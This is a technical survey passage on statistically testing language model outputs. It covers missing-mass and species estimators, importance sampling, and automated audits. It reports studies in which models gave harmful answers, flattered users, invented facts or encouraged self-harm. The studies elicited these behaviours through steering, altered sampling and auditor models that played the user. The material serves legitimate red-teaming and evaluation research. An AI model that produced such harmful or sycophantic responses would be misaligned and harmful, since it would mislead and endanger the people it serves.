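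There is little evidence for any criterion that a higher score predicts more failures. Such evidence must account for the size of the test run, as code coverage shows. Larger sets of tests usually cover more code and find more bugs, so coverage and the number of bugs found rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Inozemtseva and Holmes found no strong correlation between coverage and the effectiveness of a set of tests once they controlled for its size. Tambon and colleagues also controlled for size, so theirs is the best direct evidence for any criterion here, although it concerns tests of short programs and not a chatbot's responses.

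### Why no criterion is neutral

A coverage criterion can't spread tests over the differences between responses unless someone judges which differences matter more. Satosi Watanabe published an argument in 1969 that shows why. Given four responses, every possible group of them can be treated as a property that its members share. There are 16 such groups, including the empty one. Any two responses are both inside four of the groups and both outside another four, so they agree on 8 of the 16 properties. The count is the same for two responses that reword each other as for two that seem unrelated, so it can't measure similarity until someone gives some properties more weight than others.

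That decision depends on how an embedding model was trained, which attributes a grid uses, or what a specification's authors wrote down. For a reference set, it depends on whose responses were included. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that this includes who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and what happened when the judges disagreed.

The choice of classes can change a coverage score even when the responses stay the same. Sample B reached five of ten classes. If the tester splits one of the classes it missed into six finer ones, B's coverage falls to 5 of 15, or 33 percent. If the tester instead splits one of the classes it reached, and the 20 responses in that class include all six kinds, coverage rises to 10 of 15, or 67 percent. Testers who want a meaningful score should fix their classes before the run and draw the finest distinctions where a small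 difference in meaning could turn a correct answer into a failure.

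## How much can a test run tell us about outputs it has not seen?

A tester can estimate how much of a model's output probability belongs to classes already seen in a sample, even without a list of all the classes. The main evidence is the number of classes that appeared only once. If a thousand responses fall into 20 classes and every class has come up dozens of times, the next response will probably belong to one of those 20. If many of the classes have come up only once, the next response could easily belong to a new class.

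Ecologists use this kind of reasoning because they can't catch every animal. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest. They found 6,144 species, and there were certainly more. *STADS* applies the ecologists' statistics to software by treating each test as a specimen and the behaviour it produces as the specimen's species. For a language model, the specimens are responses and the species are semantic classes. The central hypothesis is that the rare species already found give information about the species not yet found.

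Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because a slightly heavier load has a slightly larger effect. John Rushby argued in 1992 that software lacks this continuity, so testing reveals little about untested cases. Böhme replies that the species statistics don't assume continuity. Unlike adaptive random testing, they work even if failures are scattered at random, as long as the tester also samples at random.

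### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all classes that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate it during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their estimate is the number of classes seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of responses, n:

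estimated missing mass = f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one response from the sample and check whether its class appears among the others. It will not if the class is a singleton, meaning that it appeared only once. Of the n responses, f₁ belong to singleton classes, so f₁/n is the fraction that would be new to the rest of the sample.

The algebra is just as short. If class i has probability pᵢ, then n independent responses all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore

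E[M after n responses] = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

A class appears exactly once in n + 1 responses if one of them falls in it and the other n don't. Any of the n + 1 could be the one, so

E[f₁ after n + 1 responses] = (n + 1) × Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of classes that appear exactly once in n + 1 responses, divided by n + 1, equals the expected missing mass after n responses. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, also uses this identity. The tester has only n responses and so uses f₁/n, which is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. The result holds for any number of classes and any probabilities.

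### The Chao estimate

Estimating the number of classes is harder. Anne Chao's formula, from 1984, also uses f₂, the number of classes seen exactly twice. If S is the number of classes in the sample, then

estimated number of classes = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

When no class has appeared exactly twice, the added term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, where f₁ is the number of classes seen once. If far more classes appeared once than twice, the sample probably missed many other rare classes.

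The Chao estimate of the number of unseen classes comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the expected numbers of classes seen zero, one and two times, the inequality gives approximately f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least about f₁²/(2f₂). The estimate is therefore a lower bound on average. The two sides are equal only when all the rare classes are equally likely, so the true number could be far higher.

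Take a sample of 1,000 independent responses that fall into 120 classes, of which 30 appeared once and 10 appeared twice. Böhme also gives formulas for predicting what a longer run would find, and the last two rows use them:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Unseen classes | 30² / (2 × 10) | 45 |
| All classes | 120 + 45 | 165 |
| New classes in the next 1,000 responses | 45 × [1 − (1 − 30/45,030)¹⁰⁰⁰] | about 22 |
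| Missing mass after those responses | 3% × (45,000/45,030)¹⁰⁰¹ | about 1.5% |

The sample covers about 97 percent of the probability but at most about 73 percent of the classes. Doubling the sample would halve the missing mass, and reducing that mass to 1 percent would take about 1,650 more responses. These predictions are optimistic because they assume that exactly 45 classes remain unseen, when 45 is only a minimum.

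### How accurate is the 3 percent?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz published in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the true missing mass M satisfies

|M − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 1,000 responses and 95 percent confidence, γ is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 0.001 + 0.160, or about 16 percentage points. The tester's estimate is 3 percent, but the bound guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 19 percent. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take about 257,000 responses.

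The guarantee is this wide because it has to hold for every possible distribution. The usual error is much smaller. The standard error is approximately √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, which is 0.7 points here and suggests a range of roughly 1.6 to 4.4 percent. A tester who wants a firm guarantee can instead draw 1,000 more responses and count how many fall outside the 120 known classes. If 30 of them do, the 95 percent binomial confidence interval for the missing mass of the first sample is 2.0 to 4.3 percent.

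With only a few responses, the estimate of the missing mass can change a lot by chance. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) discusses a model that answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three singletons in 15 responses give an estimate of 20 percent. If one of the Saudi answers had been Qatar instead, the estimate would have been 13 percent.

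For illustration, Vipulanandan and colleagues assumed that the true missing mass was 21 percent, spread evenly over 21 unseen answers. The Good–Turing estimate is very close to 21 percent, but the Chao formula gives only about two unseen answers. Vipulanandan and colleagues also propose a correction that moves the missing-mass estimate towards 50 percent when it is based on too few repeated answers. On artificial data, the corrected estimate was about as accurate as plain Good–Turing.

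### How many theorems does a model know?

The largest application to language models is KnowSum, which Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, built to estimate how much a model could say but hasn't yet said. They asked nine models for mathematical theorems 30,000 times, with 20 answers per request, and for human diseases 3,000 times, with 50 answers per request. They discarded names that they couldn't find in reference works such as Wikipedia or the Human Disease Ontology, and merged names that led to the same entry. They then estimated how many new items would appear in a run 100 times as long. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

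| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

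Including an estimate of unseen items can change how models rank. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower. Li and colleagues conclude that outputs typically show only 20 to 50 percent of a model's knowledge, but the share seen is above 50 percent in 21 of the 36 combinations of model and category they report.

Some of the estimates also contradict each other. One category contains all mathematical concepts, and another contains only those with "theorem" in the name, so the second total can't be larger than the first. But the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 are 241 theorems and 203 concepts, and those for Gemini-1.5-flash are 515 and 478. For Mistral-7B, the estimates are 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

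The problem is probably the attempt to look 100 times further ahead. The classic method for predicting new classes, called Good–Toulmin, becomes unstable when the future run is longer than the past one. KnowSum uses a smoothed version, a weighted sum of the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on, up to k times. With k = 6, the lowest setting that Li and colleagues considered, the sum begins

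5.8 × f₁ − 14.3 × f₂ + 19.0 × f₃ − …

If an item seen twice appears a third time, f₂ falls by one and f₃ rises by one, which adds about 33 items to the estimate. A few chance repeats can therefore substantially change a total of a few hundred. KnowSum provides good evidence that long runs miss some of what a model can output, but its totals are too noisy to rank models with similar totals.

KnowSum discards invented theorems and diseases before counting, so a tester looking for failures would also have to change the method to keep them.

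### Undiscovered prompts and unseen answers

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, applied the species statistics to prompts instead of responses. They sought the best possible prompt for a task by combining short fragments that each improve the model's performance, such as "no filler words". They treated these fragments as the species and collected them from web pages, a language model's suggestions and the runs of an existing prompt optimiser. Missing-mass curves track how much remains to be found as sampling continues. If new samples mostly contain known fragments, the search has nearly exhausted its supply of new ones.

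Spangher and colleagues estimated the number of fragments with a variant of the Chao estimate, S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which also works when f₂ is zero. In the earlier example, it would give about 160 classes instead of 165. They then estimated how much the undiscovered fragments would improve the prompt. Midway through a run, their predictions of later improvement were off by about 5 percent. This suggests that extrapolating over short distances can work, although it tests predicted performance, not the number of missing fragments. They also point out that their estimates cover only what their own sampling methods would eventually find, so the missing mass excludes any fragment that none of those methods can produce.

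Conformal prediction aims to produce a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It uses questions with known answers to decide how large the sets need to be. This is harder for open-ended questions, because the correct answer may not be among the responses the model has given so far. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a label called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer not yet sampled. A set with this label always contains the correct answer but gives the user very little information, so the method tries to use the label as rarely as possible, partly by estimating the missing mass with Good–Turing.

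A model can have a low missing mass without having produced the correct answer. If it gives the same wrong answer a hundred times, its estimated missing mass is zero. The method therefore needs the questions with known answers to keep its guarantee. On three open-ended tasks and two language models, Noorani and colleagues' method kept its guarantee and used the uninformative label significantly less often than earlier methods.

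They also derived a rule for dividing a budget between prompts. Sampling continues on a prompt as long as one more response is expected to reduce its missing mass by enough. By the same algebra as before, the expected reduction is about 2f₂/n², which is 0.002 percentage points in the example with 1,000 responses.

This rule is better suited to collecting answers than to finding failures. The first response reduces the missing mass by ten percentage points for a prompt with ten equally likely answers, but by only 0.01 points for a prompt with 10,000. The rule would therefore take few samples from the second prompt, although a tester might expect more surprises among its many unseen responses.

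### When the search avoids repeats

Good–Turing requires independent draws from the distribution the tester cares about. A thousand responses to one prompt provide no information about other prompts, and ten responses to each of 100 prompts are not equivalent to 1,000 independent draws from everything users ask. To estimate the missing mass for real use, a tester has to draw a new prompt at random from realistic traffic for each response and use the deployed model's sampling settings. Böhme also recommends starting every test from the same state, which for a chatbot with memory means clearing the memory between tests.

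A search that avoids repeats violates Good–Turing's requirement that samples be independent. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely classes of response, and a tester keeps asking the model for something it hasn't said before. If the model complies, its first ten responses cover each class once. Good–Turing then estimates the missing mass at 100 percent, when the true figure is zero. The estimate can also be too low. If a search gets stuck on rewordings of one prompt, it may keep finding the same few classes, and the estimate will be close to zero however many more classes other prompts could produce.

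Researchers have studied this problem, called adaptive bias, in fuzzers that use coverage as feedback (greybox fuzzers). Because such a fuzzer builds on its earlier finds, its chance of reaching a particular error rises during the run, but standard estimators assume that the chance stays the same. The first results, reported in *STADS*, came from six programs that the fuzzer AFL tested for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had a reasonably low bias, which shrank as the runs got longer.

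*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a run orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level. Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes software look safer than it is.

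In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues reduced the bias by dividing a run into short stretches. The fuzzer's behaviour changes little within a stretch, so shuffling the tests there makes them close to independent draws. The researchers estimated the rate of new coverage in many stretches and extrapolated the trend. Their error was at least ten times smaller than the standard method's on four of five programs.

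It's still unclear when an estimate from an adaptive search can be trusted. One proposed rule is to wait until the number of classes seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test this rule, partly on artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. The plan contains no results.

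These repairs rely on code coverage, and nobody in this line of work has tried them on searches of a language model's outputs. A simpler option for testers of a language model is to use the adaptive search only to find failures, and to use part of the budget for ordinary random sampling to estimate the missing mass.

### Several classes in one response

One test can belong to many classes, as when a program run executes many pieces of code or a long response makes many claims. The estimated probability of finding something new, which is the number of singleton classes divided by the number of tests, can then exceed 1. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the first run of a program reaches 23 pieces of code, so the estimate is 23. It falls to 0.04 after 99 runs, but the 100th run takes a long, unfamiliar path and raises it to 10.21.

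Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. After 100 runs, three do, so the estimate is 3 percent. On eight real programs, their estimator's median error was one-fifth that of Good–Turing. The same change would help a tester who splits responses into claims. If one answer contains 12 claims that appear nowhere else in the sample, it should count once, not 12 times.

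### Finer classes raise the estimate

Splitting classes can only raise the missing mass or leave it unchanged, because a response that is new under a coarse grouping is also new under any finer version of it. If every distinct wording is its own class, nearly every long response is a singleton, and the estimated missing mass is close to 100 percent. If all answers about refunds form one class, an answer that falsely promises 90 days falls into a class already seen, and the estimate can be close to zero.

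Small grouping errors can greatly change both estimates. The entailment test that Lamb and colleagues used made most of its mistakes by splitting responses that belonged together. Spangher and colleagues matched their prompt fragments by word overlap, which could also count a paraphrase as something new. Suppose that, in the sample of 1,000 responses, the grouping rule wrongly gives each of 20 responses from common classes its own class. Only 2 percent of the responses are affected, but the number of singletons rises from 30 to 50, the estimated missing mass from 3 to 5 percent, and the Chao estimate from 165 classes to 265. Before relying on either estimate, a tester should read the singletons to check that they are different, which takes little time when there are only 30.

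### Rare failures and the rule of three

A missing mass of 3 percent could consist of 45 classes that each have a probability of 1 in 1,500. It could also consist mostly of classes that each have a probability of 1 in a million, and there could be nearly 30,000 of them. The sample doesn't rule out either possibility. If the model answers a million requests a day, about 30,000 responses a day will belong to classes that the tester has never seen.

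The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen responses are. Spangher and colleagues faced a similar problem with their prompt fragments, since an undiscovered fragment could have an unexpectedly large effect. They tried to fit a statistical model to the largest effects, but the fit failed.

If a test run finds no failures, the missing mass does limit how often failures can occur. Böhme treats responses that fail as separate classes from those that don't. All the failing classes are then unseen, so their total probability can't exceed the missing mass, which is about 3 percent in the example. A simpler calculation gives a much tighter limit. If the model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

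p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 1,000 responses fails, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. The missing mass is still useful because it doesn't depend on a definition of failure. The tester can also use it to detect that the model still produces unfamiliar kinds of response, including some that nobody thought to write a requirement for.

Even the tighter limit allows up to 3,000 failures a day in a system that produces a million responses a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one response in a million fails, a tester needs about three million responses without a failure. These limits hold only if the judge recognises every failure. If it misses half of them at random, a run of n responses with no recorded failures limits the true rate only to about 6/n. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the run puts no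 limit on how often that kind occurs, however many responses it includes.

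## How well does likelihood-based sampling find rare failures?

Random draws from the model produce failures as often as users would encounter them, if the prompts come from realistic traffic and the sampling settings match those in use. Suppose the shop's assistant promises 90 days in 1 response out of 100, allows the return of opened items in 1 out of 1,000, and offers to refund postage in 1 out of 100,000. A sample of 1,000 responses will almost certainly contain the first failure, but it has a 63 percent chance of containing the second and a 1 percent chance of containing the third. A tester who finds only the first two has still found the failures that account for 99.9 percent of the wrong answers customers would get.

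The same sample estimates how common each failure is. If a failure occurs k times in n responses, the estimate is k/n, with a relative standard error of about 1/√k, or about 10 percent when k is 100. A search that favours unusual responses changes how often each kind of response appears, so k/n no longer estimates how common a failure is.

Likelihood-based sampling needs many responses to find rare failures. Collecting a hundred examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses takes about a million responses, and a person or an automated grader has to judge them all.

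### Ten thousand answers per request

Many tests use only one answer per prompt, which can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, worded plainly and without any attack technique. For each request, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most likely token, and 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A model trained as a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

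| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B seemed at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, but less safe beyond that.

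With so many answers per request, even a very accurate judge can greatly inflate the results. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never fails will appear to give a harmful answer to 63 percent of the requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge is better than that. Even if every answer it flagged for that model was a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, its error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. The judge would have to err about seven times as often on Llama-3.1-8B to explain its 74 percent, so most of the increase is probably real. The percentages don't measure how many distinct failures there were, and a request with one harmful answer counts the same as a request with thousands.

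### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from an altered model that fails more often, and then correcting for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability of response x under the original model, q(x) its probability under the altered one, and S the set of responses that fail. The failure rate is

P(S) = Σ p(x) over x in S = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] over x in S

The second sum is an average over draws from the altered model, in which every failing response counts p(x)/q(x) and every other response counts zero. With n draws from the altered model, the estimate is therefore

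estimated P(S) = (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) over the draws that fail

The estimate is right on average, as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. How far a single estimate strays depends on the altered model. Suppose that only two responses fail, A and B, and that the original model produces one of them in 1 response out of 10,000:

| Failing response | Original model | Altered model 1 | Weight | Altered model 2 | Weight |
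|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00016 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

A hundred draws from model 1 contain about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is about 0.0001. Its standard error is 10 percent, and plain sampling would need about a million draws to match that. Model 2 fails just as often but almost never produces B. In 99 runs out of 100, its draws contain only A and the estimate is about 20 percent too low. In the remaining run, B appears and the estimate is about 20 times too high.

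Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then blended the altered model with the original to keep the two close. On the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 draws from the altered model generally agreed with those from 10,000 draws from the original. They also estimated how often two models invent facts or flatter the user, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer draws, with larger reductions for rarer behaviours.

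That saving is in samples per request and leaves out the search for a good altered model, which Angell and colleagues ran once per target model on a tenth of the requests. The benchmark is also weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses on average, a sample of 10,000 contains none 37 percent of the time, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which this happened. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check with 10,000 samples.

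These estimates take much less computation than plain sampling, which made it practical to test how wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer was 1 in 5,000 with the original wording and 45 percent with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A very accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

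Estimates for many prompts can help to predict the worst case. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of the rewordings and predicted the worst cases among the other 70 percent quite accurately. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had a rewording in the first. This overlap makes the experiment an easy test of how well the method predicts risk on unseen requests.

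### PosteriorBench

In the table above, model 1 works well because it produces A and B in the same proportions as the original model, 80 to 20. The ideal altered model would produce nothing but failures, in exactly those proportions. Statisticians call this target distribution the posterior, and it is defined by

p_S(x) = p(x) / P(S) for x in S, and 0 otherwise

A tester who could sample from the distribution of a model's failures with little compute would see what those failures typically look like without waiting for them to occur. The benchmark *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) measured how close existing methods come to doing this.

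They used two scores based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions. If q_S is the distribution of the altered model's failures, then

forward KL = Σ p_S(x) × ln[p_S(x) / q_S(x)]

reverse KL = Σ q_S(x) × ln[q_S(x) / p_S(x)]

Forward KL measures coverage, because it is high when the altered model rarely produces failures that are common in the original. Reverse KL measures realism, and it is high when the altered model often produces failures that the original almost never would. Both are zero for a perfect match. The next table adds a third failing response, C, a strange text that makes up only a billionth of the original model's failures:

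| Source of the failures | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 20% | almost 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Altered model that misses B | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0% | 1.20 | 0.22 |
| Altered model that adds C | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.69 | 9.67 |

To estimate the true posterior, Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, to each of 20 prompts taken from real chat logs. Each response was at most 50 tokens long. They searched the billion responses for seven behaviours that a text pattern can detect, such as an em dash, a Chinese character, a swear word, a mention of goblins, or a word repeated three times in a row. From the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, they chose 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

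A method passes a task only if at least 10 percent of its responses show the behaviour and each response costs no more than two inferences. An inference here means generating or scoring one response. The benchmark also counts the inferences spent on building the altered model. No method was both cheap and accurate:

| Family of methods | How it makes the behaviour more likely | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
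| Prompting | Adds an instruction, or chooses among many that another model wrote | Improves little after about 100,000 inferences, still far from the posterior |
| Steering | Shifts the model's internal activity | Failed every run on 9 of the 21 tasks |
| Fine-tuning on collected examples | Draws from the original model until it has enough examples, then trains on them | Keeps improving, but needs about a million inferences to catch up with prompting |
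| Five earlier training methods | Learn from examples that they find during training | Find too few examples on the rarest tasks |

Almost none of the earlier training methods, one of which uses GFlowNets, beat simple fine-tuning at any budget. In theory they should need fewer inferences, because examples become easier to find as the altered model improves. But on the eight rarest tasks, the original model shows the behaviour less than once in 10,000 responses, so these methods start with almost no examples to train on. Whether steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity, as it always produced enough em dashes and swear words but never enough mentions of goblins.

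The methods differed widely on the task of swearing in an answer to "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" After 3.7 million inferences, fine-tuning reached a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3, and the examples read like ordinary explanations with a swear word in them. The best prompting method scored about 25 on both after 19,000 inferences. Steering scored 50 and 47, and its example was mostly scrambled letters with a swear word in it.

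A divergence of 25 over 50 tokens is only 0.5 per token. The altered model reaches it by making each token of a typical failure 1.65 times less likely than it should be, which makes the whole failure about 75 billion (1.65⁵⁰) times less likely. Small errors multiply over more tokens in longer responses, so the problem is harder for real chatbots.

The divergence also determines how well importance sampling works. An accurate estimate needs about e^(forward KL) failing responses from the altered model. In the swearing task, that means about 22 for the fine-tuned model and about 80 billion for the prompted one. With fewer, the estimate is likely to be too low, as with model 2. Xun and colleagues tested this with 960 draws per altered model. For the models where 960 should be enough in theory, the typical estimate was only 7 percent too low. The other models mostly gave underestimates, so a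 tester who relies on a poor altered model will tend to think the original is safer than it is.

On average, estimates from the best prompting methods were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90, and those from fine-tuning at its largest budget by a factor of about four. For a single task, plain sampling would have been more accurate. Four million ordinary responses would contain about 40 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, which gives an error of about 16 percent. Importance sampling is therefore useful mainly when one altered model works for many prompts, as it did for Angell and colleagues.

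Some design choices help. Among the ways of choosing a prompt from the candidates, using an estimate of reverse KL gave the best match to the posterior, while picking the prompt that produced the behaviour most often gave the worst. A weighted mixture of 16 prompts covered more of the posterior than the best single prompt, without becoming less realistic. Having the original model help generate the response also brought the distributions closer together.

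The small model and simple text patterns made it feasible to collect a billion labelled responses, but they limit what the benchmark shows. Xun and colleagues also ran the prompting and steering methods on two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, with two tasks each, and the divergences were still high. They then tried two behaviours that only a language model can judge, false claims of having a human body and direct encouragement of suicide, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these than on the main benchmark. All of these tests used fixed prompts, so they did not cover how to find the prompts that cause failures.

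### Eliciting rare behaviour in automated audits

Some testers mainly need examples of failures, to diagnose them or to train a monitor, and don't need an exact probability. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends an auditing tool called BLOOM for this purpose. BLOOM starts with a description of an unwanted behaviour. One language model, the auditor, invents scenarios in which the behaviour might occur and plays the user in a conversation with the model under test. It then scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour.

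Skapars and Manino's WILT extends BLOOM in two ways. The auditor uses the scores from earlier attempts to revise its approach, and the software samples the tested model's replies from an altered distribution in which the behaviour is more likely. To keep the examples realistic, Skapars and Manino chose among attempts so that the average token probability under the unaltered model was no lower than with ordinary BLOOM.

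The tests of WILT covered four models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, with 100 three-turn conversations for each combination. WILT scored higher than ordinary BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations, even though BLOOM had the same computing time and could keep the best of several attempts. The largest gains changed how the models compared. Qwen3.5-4B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B by over 30 points on encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice when tested with ordinary BLOOM, but the two looked equally unsafe with WILT. Qwen3.5-4B's average presence score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51 to 100 percent of the maximum.

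That 100 percent doesn't mean the model usually encourages self-harm. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies it took, on average, before the best one scored as high as a single reply from the altered distribution. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. Self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B took 898 replies. Political bias in the same model started with a similar gap in scores but took only 63, so presence scores don't reliably show how frequent a behaviour is.

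Token probabilities don't measure how often a failure occurs either. An average token probability of 40 percent shows that the text is fairly natural for the unaltered model. But a failure's frequency is the total probability of all the responses that show it, and a few natural examples aren't enough to calculate that total.

Ordinary sampling eventually produced equally strong examples, which supports the claim that these failures belong to the model and not just to the altered distribution. However, the examples weren't the same, and the altered distribution didn't make all strong examples more likely. WILT is probably good for showing that a behaviour exists but weaker for finding the forms it takes. Its results also depend on an automated judge, although a second auditor model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the methods in much the same order.

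### How should a tester score an estimate?

For testers who want a probability, which estimation method to trust depends on which mistakes they mind most. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem for a slightly different case, in which the input is random and the model always picks its most likely token. Wu and Hilton used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and tested how well each method estimated the probability that a random input would make the model choose a particular token. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and kept tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

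With that budget, plain sampling estimates the probability of a 1-in-10-million event as zero more than 99 percent of the time. It would also give zero for an event a trillion times rarer, so the estimate is nearly useless. Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate into its tail. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better.

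They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and e the estimate, then

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low, which suits a tester who worries more about missing a danger than about a false alarm. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment uses the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

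Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the formula with a more general one:

loss = ∫ from p to e of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α determines which errors the loss penalizes more. When α is 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

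They also proposed a new estimator that divides a rare event into stages. If an event requires six stages and a tenth of the cases that reach each stage pass it, its probability is one in a million, and a tester can estimate each stage from a modest sample. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method had the lowest loss on two of the three models and roughly tied for the lowest on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. The methods that search for triggering inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

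These results come from tiny models and single tokens, so they may not carry over to whole responses. Estimating in stages also requires a measure of how close a case is to failing. This is easy for a single token because the model gives every token a score, but many chatbot failures have no obvious halfway point. Xun and colleagues left such methods out of PosteriorBench for this reason.

### Repeated answers and the invalid tail

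Random sampling spends most of its budget on responses that the tester has already seen. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, give the example of GPT-5.5, which repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked it to name a random city. The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, and they studied why it often disappoints. They defined two quantities for a prompt with a set V of valid responses:

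validity = Σ p(x) over x in V

diversity = e^H / |V|

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid responses only, so diversity is 1 if they are all equally likely. Across 14 models, two problems forced a trade-off between validity and diversity. One is the order in which models rank tokens. Many valid tokens rank below invalid ones, so any cutoff that keeps those valid tokens also keeps invalid ones. In a story written by a 35-billion-parameter model, valid next tokens still appeared among invalid ones far down a list of 80,000. Larger models were only slightly better.

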